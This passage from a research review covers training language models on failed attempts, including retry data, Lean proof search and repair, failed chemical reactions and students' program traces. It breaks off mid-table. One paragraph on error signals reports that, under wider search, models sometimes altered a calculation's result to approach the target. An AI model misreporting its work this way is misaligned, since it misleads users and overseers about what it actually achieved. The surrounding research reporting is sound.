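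Training all the weights on the same retry data raised average accuracy to 96.9%, compared with 96.2% for a model trained on retry data from the beginning. The first model had trained on twice as many tokens in total, and the difference was not significant when the totals were equal. A model can therefore learn correction later in training, but this seems to require more than a small adjustment to its weights. Ye and colleagues conjecture that a model has to reorganize its internal calculations to look for an alternative after a mistake, which is a different task from writing the next step of a correct solution.

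### Artificial mistakes and the model's own

A later experiment on models already trained on ordinary text had much worse results. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, made by Alibaba, Google and Meta, on four-digit multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles. They trained one version of each model only on correct working, and another on data in which a fifth of the examples contained one to four mistakes. Each mistake was followed by an announcement of the mistake and the correct step. The researchers masked the mistakes.

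Training on the mistakes brought little or no gain in multiplication. In Sudoku, two of the models gained roughly 10 percentage points and the third gained nothing. To find out why, Wu and colleagues stopped a solution just after an error and let the model continue. In Sudoku, Alibaba's Qwen model flagged 94% of artificial errors but only 8% of natural errors, meaning those made by a model trained on correct working. For Google's Gemma model in multiplication, the figures were 83% and 20%. Qwen flagged 78% of the natural errors in multiplication but corrected only 40% of them, and it sometimes flagged a mistake and then wrote the same wrong number again.

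For each of 100 natural errors in multiplication, Wu and colleagues drew 10,000 artificial ones. The exact natural error turned up at least 95% of the time for every model, so the artificial errors were not obviously the wrong kind. But the program placed them at random, including where the model would have had no difficulty. A model's own errors occur where its calculation has gone wrong, and the same weakness may keep it from noticing them. This is a more demanding version of the point behind DAgger, the imitation-learning method that trains a learner in the situations its own mistakes produce. It also resembles the self-correction blind spot, in which models miss errors in their own answers that they would correct in someone else's.

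Wu and colleagues' result agrees with Ye and colleagues' failure to teach correction with LoRA, but not with Ye and colleagues' success in full training. The experiments differ in the amount of training, the starting model and the kind of mistake, and nobody has separated the effects of these differences. The result also strengthens the concern that human process records show people's mistakes instead of the model's own.

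Even a model that can recognize a wrong step may not be able to correct it. In *Step Back to Leap Forward*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.2 models on Countdown solutions that ended with a wrong step, which was masked, and a marker meaning "backtrack". When the models wrote their most probable answer, the 1-billion-parameter model solved 28.9% of problems, compared with 28.6% after training on correct solutions alone. The 3-billion-parameter model solved 27.6%, compared with 34.0%.

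Accuracy rose to 73.5% for the smaller model and 64.1% for the larger one when a separate procedure ran the search. The procedure sampled 32 continuations, used the marker to decide which ones to back up by one step, and chose the candidate to which the model assigned the highest probability. Training had given the model a useful signal that something was wrong, but most of the repeated attempts came from the search procedure.

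### Learning from wrong solutions without imitating them

Researchers can collect a model's own mistakes instead of writing mistakes for it. Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) did this in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, using two 7-billion-parameter models and two standard sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote new problems with solutions. The smaller models trained on these and then attempted the problems, and a program sorted the attempts into correct and incorrect by their final answers.

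Training the models to make a whole wrong solution less probable than a whole right one brought no improvement over training on right solutions alone. A wrong solution usually contains many good steps, and this method penalizes all of them. Setlur and colleagues therefore looked for the step that did the damage. From each point in a wrong solution, they had the model complete the work several times and counted how often it reached the right answer. If $Q_i$ is the chance of success after step $i$, the value of that step is

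$$A_i = Q_i - Q_{i-1}.$$

If eight of ten continuations from just before a step succeed, but only one of ten from just after it does, the value of the step is −0.7. The researchers cut each wrong solution off at the first step where the estimated chance of success was lowest, and trained the model to prefer a correct solution over this fragment. Accuracy rose about as much as they would have expected from eight times as many synthetic problems with correct solutions. Adding the model's own correct solutions raised it only as much as doubling that data would have.

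Another of their tests shows why retracting a mistake matters. They inserted misleading steps into correct solutions without marking them as mistakes, but kept the right final answers. A model trained on this text did worse than the model that had supplied the misleading steps, and it often produced similar steps itself. Ye and colleagues' false starts were harmless, and even useful, partly because each was marked as wrong. Edited papers can also contain unmarked mistakes, so removing failed attempts doesn't guarantee clean data.

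$Q_i$ is also the probability of success that a well-calibrated model would give if asked partway through a problem. Setlur and colleagues used $Q_i$ to choose training examples but did not train the models to state it.

Uncorrected mistakes do not always do much harm. *Shape of Thought* (2025) fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter model on mathematical reasoning, a quarter of which was flawed from start to finish. The model did about as well as one trained on human-written solutions, but five percentage points worse than one trained on clean model-written solutions. Accuracy fell steadily as the flawed share grew to 100%. Even the flawed model-written text was easier for the model to predict than the human solutions, so the comparison between them does not isolate the effect of errors.

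*Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025) reports that, for ordinary web text, a small GPT-2 model predicted clean text only slightly worse after incorrect data was added to its training set. This tolerance makes training on messy records less risky, but gives no reason to expect a benefit.

### Habits that reinforcement learning can build on

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) asked what a model needs before reinforcement learning begins. They gave two models with 3 billion parameters, Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.2, the same reinforcement learning on Countdown. Both started with similarly low accuracy, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%. Before this training, Qwen already regularly checked its results and abandoned approaches that failed, while Llama rarely did either.

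Gandhi and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama on a small set of Countdown solutions, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that used backtracking, either alone or with checking, setting subgoals or working backward from the target. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. Llama improved just as much when fine-tuned only on solutions that used the same methods but reached the wrong answer. When the solutions were replaced with meaningless placeholder text of the same length, Llama scored only 30 to 35%, so the extra length alone did not help.

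They also used training data that was closer to natural text than the other groups' data. Backtracking and checking were rare in a sample of 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical web pages, which is consistent with the complaint about finished texts. They selected one set of pages that showed the four habits and another that hardly did, and had a larger Qwen model rewrite both sets as questions, thoughts and answers. They then continued pretraining separate versions of Llama on 8.3 million tokens from one set or the other. After reinforcement learning on Countdown, the version trained on pages with the four habits performed about as well as Qwen, while the control version improved little.

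This is good evidence that a modest amount of text can give a model useful habits, even if the text doesn't reach the right answer. It is weaker evidence about dead ends, because the richer pages differed from the others in checking, subgoals and working backward as well as backtracking, and a model had rewritten all of them. The final test was also still Countdown. None of these groups repeated Ye and colleagues' equal-token pretraining comparison on natural text, or on a model as large as current commercial ones.

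Together, the experiment and Qin and colleagues' results support Xiang and colleagues' proposal to train models on written-out searches before reinforcement learning. The model learns from these searches to try other approaches, and reinforcement learning then selects the ways of searching that work. The quality of the original searches therefore matters less than it does for a model that will only imitate them.

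### Error signals that the text leaves out

Ye and colleagues found that a model's internal state often indicates when it has made a mistake, even if its training data contained none. They froze a model trained only on correct solutions. They then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal state, along with a small adjustment to the model's input layer, to judge whether the quantity the model had just named was ready to calculate. The probe was right 99% of the time over all quantities and detected about 60% of the model's own first errors.

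The lower figure is the relevant one for self-correction. It means that in more than half of these cases the information was present just after the model had chosen the wrong quantity, but the model had no way to act on it and continued. In the other cases, the probe found no sign of an error. When Ye and colleagues used the probe to send the model back for another try, accuracy on one of the hardest tests rose only from 78% to 80%, while pretraining on retry data raised it to about 95%. A perfect detector would have helped much more than the probe did. A model trained on correct work therefore needs almost no extra training to notice an error, but it does need more to find the right alternative.

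Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, found a similar gap in a model with 3 million parameters trained on Countdown searches with explicit backtracking. Simple probes could predict from the model's internal state whether its final answer would be right. By the end of a trace, their AUROC was about 0.94, meaning they ranked a random successful trace above a random failed one about 94% of the time. But pushing the internal state in the direction associated with success did not reliably improve the model's reasoning.

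A probe can rank traces well and still be poorly calibrated. Suppose a probe gave a 99% probability of success to every trace that would succeed and 98% to every trace that would fail. Its AUROC would be 1, but if half of the traces failed, its expected calibration error would be about 0.49. Probes are also tools for researchers, and a user who sees only the model's text doesn't see the probe's output.

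The experiments in this group measured accuracy, error detection and the number of retries. None of them had the models state their confidence, although some of the data would make confidence easy to study. In a model trained on retry data, the probability of the "go back" marker just after a false start is an implicit estimate of the probability that something is wrong. Researchers could check these estimates, because the program that generated the problem can also determine whether there was an error.

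The models also did not have to report a failure to anyone. A search trace records abandoned branches because its format requires it, and a "go back" marker is a step in the solution, not an admission to a reader. Wu and colleagues did not penalize false alarms, so a model could announce mistakes it had not made without losing credit, as long as the next step was right. One observation by Yang and colleagues suggests that more searching can even reduce honesty. As their procedure explored more candidates, fewer answers openly missed the target, but more of the remaining errors were ones in which the model had altered the result of its last calculation to bring it closer to the target.

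## Failed proofs and failed laboratory experiments as training data

In formal mathematics and chemistry, researchers can check a failure without relying on anyone's opinion. A proof assistant is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, and a chemist can measure how much of the intended product a reaction gave. Records from these fields can therefore be labeled as successes or failures, like those from number games, but are closer to real work. The labels are much better for proofs, because a failed reaction rarely shows why it failed.

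### Failed branches in a formal proof

Lean, a widely used proof assistant, keeps track of a proof state, which consists of the facts available so far and the goal that remains. The user changes the state with commands called tactics. An, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learn from Failure*, give a small example, a proof that p1 implies "p1 or p2":

```
intro h1        assume p1            goal: p1 or p2
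apply or.inr    choose the right     goal: p2
   (no way forward, go back one step)
apply or.inl    choose the left      goal: p1
exact h1        use the assumption   proof complete
```

Lean rejects some wrong tactics immediately with an error message, but it accepts others that lead to dead ends. For example, if the goal is p1 ∨ p2 and the only assumption is p1, Lean accepts "apply or.inr" because a proof of p2 would be enough, but p1 doesn't help prove p2. Lean gives no error message for the dead end, so the prover has to recognize it or run out of options.

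A conventional AI prover consists of a language model that proposes tactics and a search program that tries them. When a branch fails, the search program returns to an earlier state and tries another proposal. The model is usually trained only on successful proofs, and its input doesn't show which branches have already failed.

### Training on whole proof searches

An and colleagues trained a model, TrialMaster, on the failed branches as well. Existing proof collections did not contain them, so the researchers generated their own data in intuitionistic propositional logic. Statements in this logic combine simple propositions with "and", "or" and "implies", and a statement counts as true only if it can be derived using the rules. A prover chooses from only about 20 tactics at each step.

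The researchers drew 200,000 theorems at random and had a standard search algorithm prove them. They made some of the algorithm's choices random to get ten proofs of each theorem, each with different dead ends. They kept 109,887 theorems with fairly short proofs for training and set aside 1,000 with longer proofs as a hard test. To produce TrialMaster, they fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 on two of the shorter search records for each training theorem. They also trained a comparison model on proofs of the same theorems with the dead ends removed.

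At test time, TrialMaster generated one tactic at a time. After Lean computed the new state, the model used the whole history, including the abandoned branches, to generate either another tactic or an instruction to backtrack. A single Lean error ended the attempt. The table shows the results on the hard test.

| Training data | Method at test time | Theorems proved | Calls to Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
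| Short search records | Model decides when to go back | 88.7% | about 18,000 |
| Short search records, failed branches masked | Model decides when to go back | 75.6% | 13,600 |
| Search records of any length | Model decides when to go back | 72.4% | – |
| Correct paths only | One tactic at a time | 59.3% | – |
| Correct paths only | Separate search program, best setting | 88.4% | 31,101 |

The gap between 88.7% and 59.3% overstates how much TrialMaster learned from failed branches. The model trained on correct paths had never seen an instruction to go back, so one wrong step could make its attempt fail. When a separate search program handled the backtracking, that model proved almost as many theorems as TrialMaster. The clearer benefit is that TrialMaster needed about 42% fewer calls to Lean, although this count excludes the computation needed to reread a long history before every step.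 Extra training text does not seem to explain the result, because training the comparison model on more correct proofs did not improve it further.

Masking the failed branches lowered the score by 13 percentage points, whereas it made little difference in Ye and colleagues' experiment with school mathematics. An and colleagues suggest that exploring branches that may fail gives the model a fuller view of the problem. The length of the mistakes may also matter. Ye and colleagues' false starts ended within a sentence, but a failed branch in a proof can run for several steps. A model trained with masking learns to leave such a branch, but not what to try while still in it.

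Longer records of failure made worse training data than shorter ones. An and colleagues suspect that too many failed paths lower the data's quality. They also stopped any attempt whose record passed 1,500 words, and a model that imitates long searches would reach that limit sooner.

TrialMaster's backtracking instructions were all correctly formatted and named states that existed. This shows that the model learned how to backtrack, but not that it did so at the right moments. Its success rate is better evidence that its persistence was useful, but An and colleagues measured that rate in a logic with few possible moves and did not test the method on general mathematics.

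### Repairing a proof that Lean rejected

In proof repair, a model reads a complete failed proof, usually with the proof assistant's error message, and writes a corrected one. For Baldur, an early example from 2023, Emily First and colleagues fine-tuned language models on proofs together with error information from the proof assistant. Developers of later provers have made repair a regular part of training.

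In *Goedel-Prover-V2*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) first fine-tuned their models on complete proofs. They then added corrections of failed proofs, written by these models and by a much larger prover from DeepSeek. In the reinforcement learning that followed, half of the tasks were to write a new proof and half were to repair a first attempt. With 32 attempts per problem, their largest model proved 88.1% of the high-school competition problems in MiniF2F. Two rounds of repair after each failed attempt raised this to 90.4%. On a harder set of 644 university competition problems, repair increased the number proved from 43 to 57.

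The repair rounds took fairly little extra compute, since they raised the limit on each attempt from 30,000 to 40,000 tokens. Without repair, the model needed 1,024 fresh attempts per problem to reach 91.8% on MiniF2F. But both figures come from a model that had trained on corrections, so they measure the benefit of repairing proofs at test time, not the benefit of training on failed ones.

Lin and colleagues also used failed proofs as a source of easier problems. An unsuccessful proof may still break a theorem into sensible smaller goals, and Lean can extract the unsolved ones as separate statements. Some of these statements are false, so the researchers added the negation of each statement to the training problems. This gives a prover practice in recognizing when a goal has no proof, a skill it also needs for the dead ends in An and colleagues' work.

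Collecting realistic mistakes is harder than checking them. *Compile to Compress* (2026) samples several proofs of each problem from the prover itself, pairs a wrong proof with a right one, and has Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a plan for getting from the wrong proof to the right one. The prover therefore trains on the kind of mistakes it makes, as the distribution-shift argument recommends. Lean checks the corrected proof but cannot check the plan, which Claude writes with access to the solution.

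Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback*, started with 39,492 correct proofs, altered them in several ways, and kept the 260,125 altered versions that Lean rejected. In most cases they replaced a theorem cited in the proof with a similar one that did not fit. They also swapped tactics for related ones, or deleted one or more lines and had DeepSeek-V3, a general language model, fill the gap. They then fine-tuned three models to explain each error and correct the proof.

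A general Qwen model with 4 billion parameters went from repairing 1.1% of the test proofs in a single try to repairing 27.4%. Some of that gain may be ordinary practice with Lean, since the untrained model was the only baseline. The 8-billion-parameter version of Goedel-Prover-V2 already knew Lean well, so its improvement from 15.5% to 34.6% is stronger evidence. Its gains were very uneven:

| Mistake in the proof | Repaired before training | Repaired after training |
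|---|---|---|
| Similar but unsuitable theorem | 12.7% | 36.8% |
| Similar but unsuitable tactic | 19.6% | 41.7% |
| One line written by DeepSeek-V3 | 20.0% | 18.5% |
| Several lines written by DeepSeek-V3 | 19.4% | 20.8% |

Training on the full dataset hardly helped with the lines that DeepSeek-V3 wrote, which are probably the most like a prover's own mistakes. This may be partly because they made up only about a sixth of the training examples, but a version trained only on single-line errors, without explanations, still repaired just 25.5% of them. Wu and colleagues likewise found that models learn to fix artificial errors much more easily than natural ones.

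Training the Qwen model to explain errors made it worse at repairing proofs. It repaired 27.4% of them when its training data included explanations and 31.2% when it didn't. But the explanations helped another model. DeepSeek's success rate was 29% with the trained Qwen model's explanations and 4% with the untrained model's. Being able to explain why a proof failed is a step toward reporting failure honestly, although Wang and colleagues did not test whether a model would report a failure that Lean had not already flagged.

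None of these provers trained on a human record of failed proofs. Mathlib, Lean's main library, does not preserve the errors its contributors made while writing proofs. Wang and colleagues describe large collections of human Lean errors as scarce, though someone may have used a smaller one. They also had trouble producing good substitutes. When they asked a language model to add an "interesting" error to a proof, it kept making the same few superficial changes. When they gave one prover's failed proofs to another to correct, the second prover usually wrote a new proof without using the failed one.

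### When a failed proof gets in the way

Ignoring a failed proof can work better than using it. *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (Li and Li, 2026) tested the general model Qwen3.6-27B and the specialized prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B without further training. Each model got difficult MiniF2F problems it had already failed to solve, with four new attempts at each. The table shows how many problems each model solved, depending on what it was given besides the problem.

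| Text shown with the problem | Qwen (167 problems) | DeepSeek-Prover (137 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Only a request for a correct, complete proof | 45 | 34 |
| Its own failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| Its own failed proof and the error message | 40 | 12 |
| The error message alone | 41 | 30 |
| A failed proof of another theorem | 42 | 33 |

In every row but the first, the prompt also stated that an earlier attempt had failed. Both models did much worse when the prompt included their own failed proof. Qwen copied it in 16.6% of its new attempts and DeepSeek-Prover in 60.8%. A failed proof of a different theorem did little harm, so the presence of a bad proof does not by itself explain the drop.

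The error message made up for most of the drop in performance for Qwen but not for DeepSeek-Prover. Most of Qwen's recovery came from 50 problems on which its failed proof used the syntax of an older version of Lean. On those problems, the message mainly indicated outdated notation, which is easier to fix than a flaw in the argument.

Li and Li then let each model make up to 64 attempts on 11 problems, repeating the whole run ten times. Qwen succeeded in 44.5% of runs when it was given its recent failed proofs and error messages, compared with 62.8% when every attempt started afresh. The sample is small enough that chance could explain this difference, but not DeepSeek-Prover's drop from 75.3% to 24.5%. Repairing failed proofs also used far more text, roughly 9,000 input tokens per attempt instead of about 100, and had no advantage when Li and Li gave both methods the same token budget.

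A model can keep trying to prove a theorem without making progress if it copies its failed proof each time. Training on corrections may help, but may not be enough. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) describes a case in which Goedel-Prover-V2, which was trained on corrections, kept revising a proof built on a faulty chain of intermediate results. Independent new attempts with the same computing budget found a valid proof. However, Wang and colleagues cite a result from Seed-Prover, another AI prover, in which repeated refinement was 32 to 128 times as efficient as independent attempts.

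The form of the training data may explain part of this disagreement. Wang and colleagues pair each broken proof with a very similar correct one, so the right response is always to keep the plan and change a detail. Training only on these pairs gives a model no examples of abandoning a plan. TrialMaster's search records and Claude's log of its work on Knuth's problem do include such examples. A collection meant to teach persistence would need both local repairs and complete changes of approach, with enough information to tell which one a failure requires.

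### Failed reactions in laboratory notebooks

Chemistry, unlike formal proof, has a well-known case of learning from human records of failure. For *Machine-learning-assisted materials discovery using failed experiments* (2016), Paul Raccuglia and colleagues went through about ten years of one laboratory's records. According to Scientific American's *Lab Failures Turn to Gold in Search for New Materials*, they compiled nearly 4,000 reactions, many of them failures that nobody had entered into a computer. The laboratory had been trying to make templated vanadium selenites, which are crystals containing vanadium, selenium, oxygen and an organic component.

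The researchers added chemical properties of the ingredients and trained a machine-learning model, much simpler than a language model, to predict whether a reaction would produce crystals. They then used it to choose conditions for organic ingredients the laboratory had never tried. ChemistryViews, a chemistry news site, reported that 89% of the model's recommended reactions succeeded, compared with 78% of those chosen with human experience. The model did equally well whether or not the new ingredients resembled the old ones.

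A model that sorts reactions into successes and failures needs examples of both, so the notebooks made the project possible. But the result doesn't show how much the failures added, because the model was compared with human choices, not with a model trained on published successes. It also doesn't show whether the model was calibrated, which would require knowing whether the model had predicted an average success probability of about 89% for the reactions it recommended.

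Raccuglia and colleagues had the advantage of working in one laboratory, on one family of materials, with fairly consistent methods. Companies have far more reactions in their electronic notebooks, but *Robust Out-of-Distribution Prediction of Buchwald-Hartwig Reactions* (2025) describes these records as noisy and inconsistent in format. (The Buchwald-Hartwig reaction is a standard way to attach nitrogen to a carbon ring in drug synthesis.) Open collections from automated experiments are narrower and scattered. Models trained on the available data often fail when both the ingredients and the conditions are new.

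The searchable fields of a lab notebook often omit details that affect the outcome. A promising reaction can fail because of the equipment, the stirring speed, the order of mixing or the method of isolating the product. A model trained only on the ingredients and the yield will then wrongly learn that the ingredients caused the failure. Air Street Press adds that scientists tend to tidy their electronic notebooks afterwards, which would remove some of the detours that make the record useful. Like any selectively labeled record, a notebook also has no results for reactions that nobody ran.

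Automated experiments avoid some of these problems. In high-throughput experimentation, machines run large grids of reactions and record every outcome in the same format, so nobody has to decide which failures to write down. *Scaling High-Throughput Experimentation Unlocks Robust Reaction-Outcome Prediction* reports training on up to 100,000 such reactions of a single type. The model was tested on Suzuki coupling, a common way to join two carbon-based molecules. With its threshold set to find half of the reactions that worked, 87.1% of the reactions it selected succeeded, compared with about 60.8% for chemists with PhD-level training. These records include the failures but not the reasoning that led a chemist from one experiment to the next, so they might improve a model's predictions of success without teaching it how to change course.

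### Failed reactions for language models

Language models can also learn to predict chemical reactions, because chemists can write each molecule as a string of characters. Given the strings for the starting materials, the model writes the string for the product. In *Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction*, Toniato, Vaucher and colleagues (2025) tested whether failed reactions would improve a model already trained on nearly 400,000 successful reactions from US patents.

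The main dataset covers reactions that attach a halogen atom, such as bromine, to a ring-shaped molecule. The hard part is predicting where on the ring the atom will go. One version of the training data had 220 correct reactions and another had 22, and both had the same 748 failures. As a baseline, the researchers fine-tuned the model on the correct reactions alone. In the alternative method, they trained a separate classifier to tell successes from failures and used its judgments as the score in reinforcement learning.

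They repeated the comparison on real results from high-throughput experiments, counting a yield of 1% or less as a failure. The table gives the share of successful reactions for which each model predicted the right product.

| Dataset | Successes used | Fine-tuned on successes | Reinforcement learning with failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halogen reactions | 22 | 54.9% | 58.6% |
| Halogen reactions | 220 | 68.5% | 63.2% |
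| Real experiments | 10% of those available | 61.0% | 64.4% |
| Real experiments | All | 87.7% | 89.1% |

On the halogen reactions, failures helped when successes were very scarce, but fine-tuning was better once there were 220 successes. Mara Graziani, one of the researchers, recommended the method for cases with many failures and very few successes in IBM Research's *How to make AI models more accurate*. The gain in the real experiments was small at both sizes. On a separate test of the smaller set, which counted a prediction as correct if the right product was among the model's top ten, the gain shrank to 1.4 percentage points.

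Toniato and colleagues generated the 748 failures in the halogen data by moving the halogen atom to a wrong position in the product, not by running experiments that failed. They kept all these wrong answers even when they removed 90% of the right ones. A ring has only a few places where the atom can go, so a list of the wrong places comes close to revealing the correct one and is much more informative than a notebook entry of "no product".

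The real failures avoid this problem, but the comparison still changed two things at once. One model was fine-tuned on successes, while the other received failures and reinforcement learning. In the real experiments, the reinforcement learning followed the fine-tuning, so that model also had more training. A version with the same reinforcement learning but no failed reactions would show how much the failures contributed.

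### Better forecasts and more successes

These results are not evidence about calibration, because Toniato and colleagues scored their models only on reactions that had worked. A model that always outputs a product also has no obvious way to predict that nothing will happen. Training on failures may teach it more chemistry and still leave it just as overconfident about reactions that will fail.

A model that gives every reaction the laboratory's average success rate is calibrated, but it cannot help a chemist choose among the reactions. The high-throughput model's precision of 87.1% shows that it is good at choosing reactions, but does not show whether its probabilities are accurate.

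Adding invented failures to training data can improve a model's choices while distorting its probabilities. In *Yield Prediction of Organic Reactions in Biased Data Sets via Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, a 2026 paper in the Journal of the American Chemical Society, chemists added invented failures to data on mostly successful reactions, and their models predicted yields better. But researchers choose how many failures to add, so they partly set the success rate in the data. Toniato and colleagues' smaller halogen set has 34 failures for every success because they removed most of the successes, not because halogen reactions nearly always fail. A developer who wants calibrated forecasts would have to correct the probabilities afterwards, using results from reactions chosen without regard to their outcome.

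Published results from failed experiments are hard to find. *Boosting Computational Catalysis and Chemical Reactivity with Artificial Intelligence*, a review, still lists the lack of published failures as a limitation and recommends electronic notebooks as part of the solution. Journals have done little to fill the gap. According to Air Street Press, the *Journal of Negative Results in Biomedicine* published around 200 papers in its fifteen years before it closed in 2017.

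In the hardest problems there may be no successes to learn from at all. Lee and Fanti (2025), in *Learning from failure to tackle extremely hard problems*, train a second model only on failed attempts. If $p(x)$ is the probability that the original model gives to an attempt $x$, and $f(x)$ the probability from the model of failures, they reject the attempt when

$$\frac{p(x)}{f(x)} < \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is a chosen threshold. A low ratio means that the attempt looks more like a past failure than like the original model's usual output. The remaining attempts provide new failures, and the process repeats.

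The main test used a small model that had learned to add numbers. A second model had to find sums that the first one got wrong, and at first it succeeded about once in 2,500 tries. With at most 7,500 checks, and with every success removed from the training data, the method raised this success rate 278-fold on average, to roughly one in nine. It worked because the failures had a pattern. Ordinary sums were nearly always failures for the second model, whereas numbers with leading zeros or many carried digits often caused errors. The method also helped a small language model on most of a set of school mathematics problems that it had almost never solved. It makes successes more frequent, but doesn't require either model to estimate how likely the next attempt is to succeed.

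Records of real detours can also be used to test models. *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which Anthropic took 129 recorded research sessions where a person had followed an unproductive direction. It showed its models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A Claude model that could see how each session ended preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion to the person's choice 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview's 64%. Anthropic had picked moments when the person chose badly, so a different suggestion had a good chance of being better. At 127 other moments, when the person's choice was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

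## Edit histories of real programmers and writers

Programmers and writers leave far more records of abandoned work than mathematicians or chemists do, because much of their software saves old versions. The mistakes in these records are real, unlike the altered proofs and misplaced halogen atoms in the earlier experiments. But an old version of a program or essay doesn't come with a proof assistant's result or a measured yield, so often the only sign of a mistake is that the author changed it.

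### What each kind of record keeps

Suppose a student on Pencil Code, a free website for learning to program, wants to draw a large dot in "babyblue", a color name that the site does not define. If the site saves the program at every run, the log might contain these lines (the notes on the right describe what happened and are not in the log):

```
14:12:05   dot babyblue, 100       error
14:12:31   dot baby blue, 100      error
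14:13:10   dot blue, 100           runs, but too dark
14:13:42   dot lightblue, 100      runs
```

A commit of the same bug fix contains only the difference between two versions that the programmer chose to save:

```
Fix dot color
- dot babyblue, 100
+ dot lightblue, 100
```

The commit leaves out "baby blue" and plain blue. If the student had saved nothing until the program worked, the commit would leave out "babyblue" too. The run log leaves out anything the student typed and deleted between runs. A keystroke log would include that, but it wouldn't show that the student rejected plain blue for being too dark.

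Professional programmers often propose changes in a pull request, a package of one or more commits that a project's maintainers can merge or reject. GitHub, the largest host of such projects, also keeps pull requests that nobody merged, so much unmerged work is public. Developers of training sets tend to discard it. Zhu, Chen and colleagues collected 16.4 million pull requests for *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing* (2026) and classed the unmerged or unapproved ones, 24.5% of the total, as noise. Yang, Wang and colleagues likewise kept only merged pull requests for *Kimi-Dev* (2025), discarding those that programmers had abandoned or replaced. This filtering keeps the model from imitating rejected code, but it also removes examples of whole approaches that failed.

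Commits do preserve some dropped work. Chopra (2026), in *Git History Is a Pangenome*, measured the histories of 306 public code repositories, counting the text in every version of every file. In a typical history, 23% of that text belongs to files that no longer exist under the same name. Programmers probably moved or renamed some of these files, and a deletion doesn't show whether the code was wrong or out of date.

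In a typical repository, only 8.7% of the tokens in a changed file are new, and the rest were already in the repository before the change. If a training example contains the whole file before and after the change, roughly 4% of its text is new, so most of the training on such examples teaches the model to copy. The developers of StarCoder, an earlier code model, mostly avoided this by training on a few lines around each change.

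Whole-file histories also contain unmarked bugs. In Chopra's example, a file has 30 versions, and version 22 fixes a bug. Training on every version includes the corrected code nine times and, if the bug was there from the start, the buggy code 21 times. Setlur and colleagues found that training on unmarked errors made a model worse at mathematics.

Removing near-duplicates doesn't reliably help. Chopra ran a widely used deduplication script across all versions of each file, and it kept the current version of only about half the files in typical repositories. For the other half, the surviving text could be a version from before a bug fix. Sorting the versions from newest to oldest before deduplicating raised the share to 94%. But the training set then consists mostly of finished files again, so a model has to train on the changes to learn from the history.

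### Students' programs, run by run

The largest study of run-by-run records, *Modeling Student Learning with 3.8 Million Program Traces* (Ross, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025), used traces that students left on the site Pencil Code between 2015 and 2024. Each trace contains the student's anonymized identity, the project's title, and every version of the program that the student ran, with the time of each run.

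The researchers continued the pretraining of GPT-2, an old language model with 124 million parameters. They trained one model on whole traces, another on only the last program in each trace, and a third on synthetic traces, which build up the same last program by adding lines. Since traces are longer than single programs, they also made smaller sets of real and synthetic traces with as many unique tokens as the last programs, and trained a model on each. All five models learned an embedding for every student, a list of 768 numbers that the model takes as input before the student's programs.

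Ross and colleagues tested the models on 200 project titles, with 50 students for each title and 20 samples per combination. They scored the final programs with BLEU, which measures how many short sequences of words two texts share. When the student and the title had both appeared in training, but not together, the trace model's final programs were about as close to the students' real ones as those from the model trained only on final programs, and they were more varied. Both results held for the model trained on token-matched traces, though it had probably seen fewer finished programs.

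The researchers repeated part of the comparison with OLMo-2, a newer model with 1 billion parameters. The table gives the BLEU scores.

| Test | Final programs only | Real traces, token-matched |
|---|---|---|
| Known student, known title | 0.262 | 0.284 |
| New student, known title | 0.246 | 0.276 |
| Known student, new title | 0.042 | 0.059 |

Ross and colleagues suggest that the advantage of traces grows with model size. The evidence is thin because they compared only two sizes, from different model families. Each score in the first two rows also has a margin of error of about 0.013, so those differences could be due to chance. The larger test did not include synthetic traces.

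BLEU measures how well a model imitates students, not whether its programs are correct. A student may have given up on their last program, and a model that reproduces it exactly still gets a perfect score.

### What the model knew about a student's next steps

Ross and colleagues then gave the trace model the beginning of a student's trace and trained simple probes on the model's internal state to predict what came later. The probes did better than a shuffled control at predicting how many more attempts the student would make, how long they would continue, whether they would backtrack, and whether their last program would run without errors.

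When the test was repeated with the student's identity swapped for someone else's, most predictions got worse, but the prediction of whether the last program would run did not. Knowing who the student was therefore helped predict how long they would keep trying, but not whether they would succeed.

The researchers reported only how well the probes separated successes from failures, so these results are not evidence of calibration. They also ran this test only on the trace model, so a model trained on final programs might contain the same information. They did compare the two models' student embeddings, and the trace model's embeddings better predicted nearly all of the students' average habits.

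Ross and colleagues counted an edit as backtracking only if it increased the edit distance between the student's current program and their final one. Edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. In the "babyblue" example, all three rejected lines are five character edits away from the final line, so no edit there counts as backtracking, even though the student dropped three ideas. The measure also treats the final program as the goal, whether or not the student was happy with it.

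### Recovering from a student's error

In the study's most useful experiment on persistence, Ross and colleagues gave every model the same programs that did not run, written by students who were not in the training data, and had it write the rest of the trace. The prompt also gave the time between the failed run and the next one. For comparison, they added a second kind of synthetic trace, in which edits could add or delete lines anywhere in the program. The table shows how often the last program in each trace ran without errors.

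| Time until the next run | Real traces | Synthetic, lines only added | Synthetic, lines added or deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 seconds | 64% | 39% | 41% |
| 1 second | 60% | 39% | 40% |
| 60 seconds | 64% | 45% | 40% |

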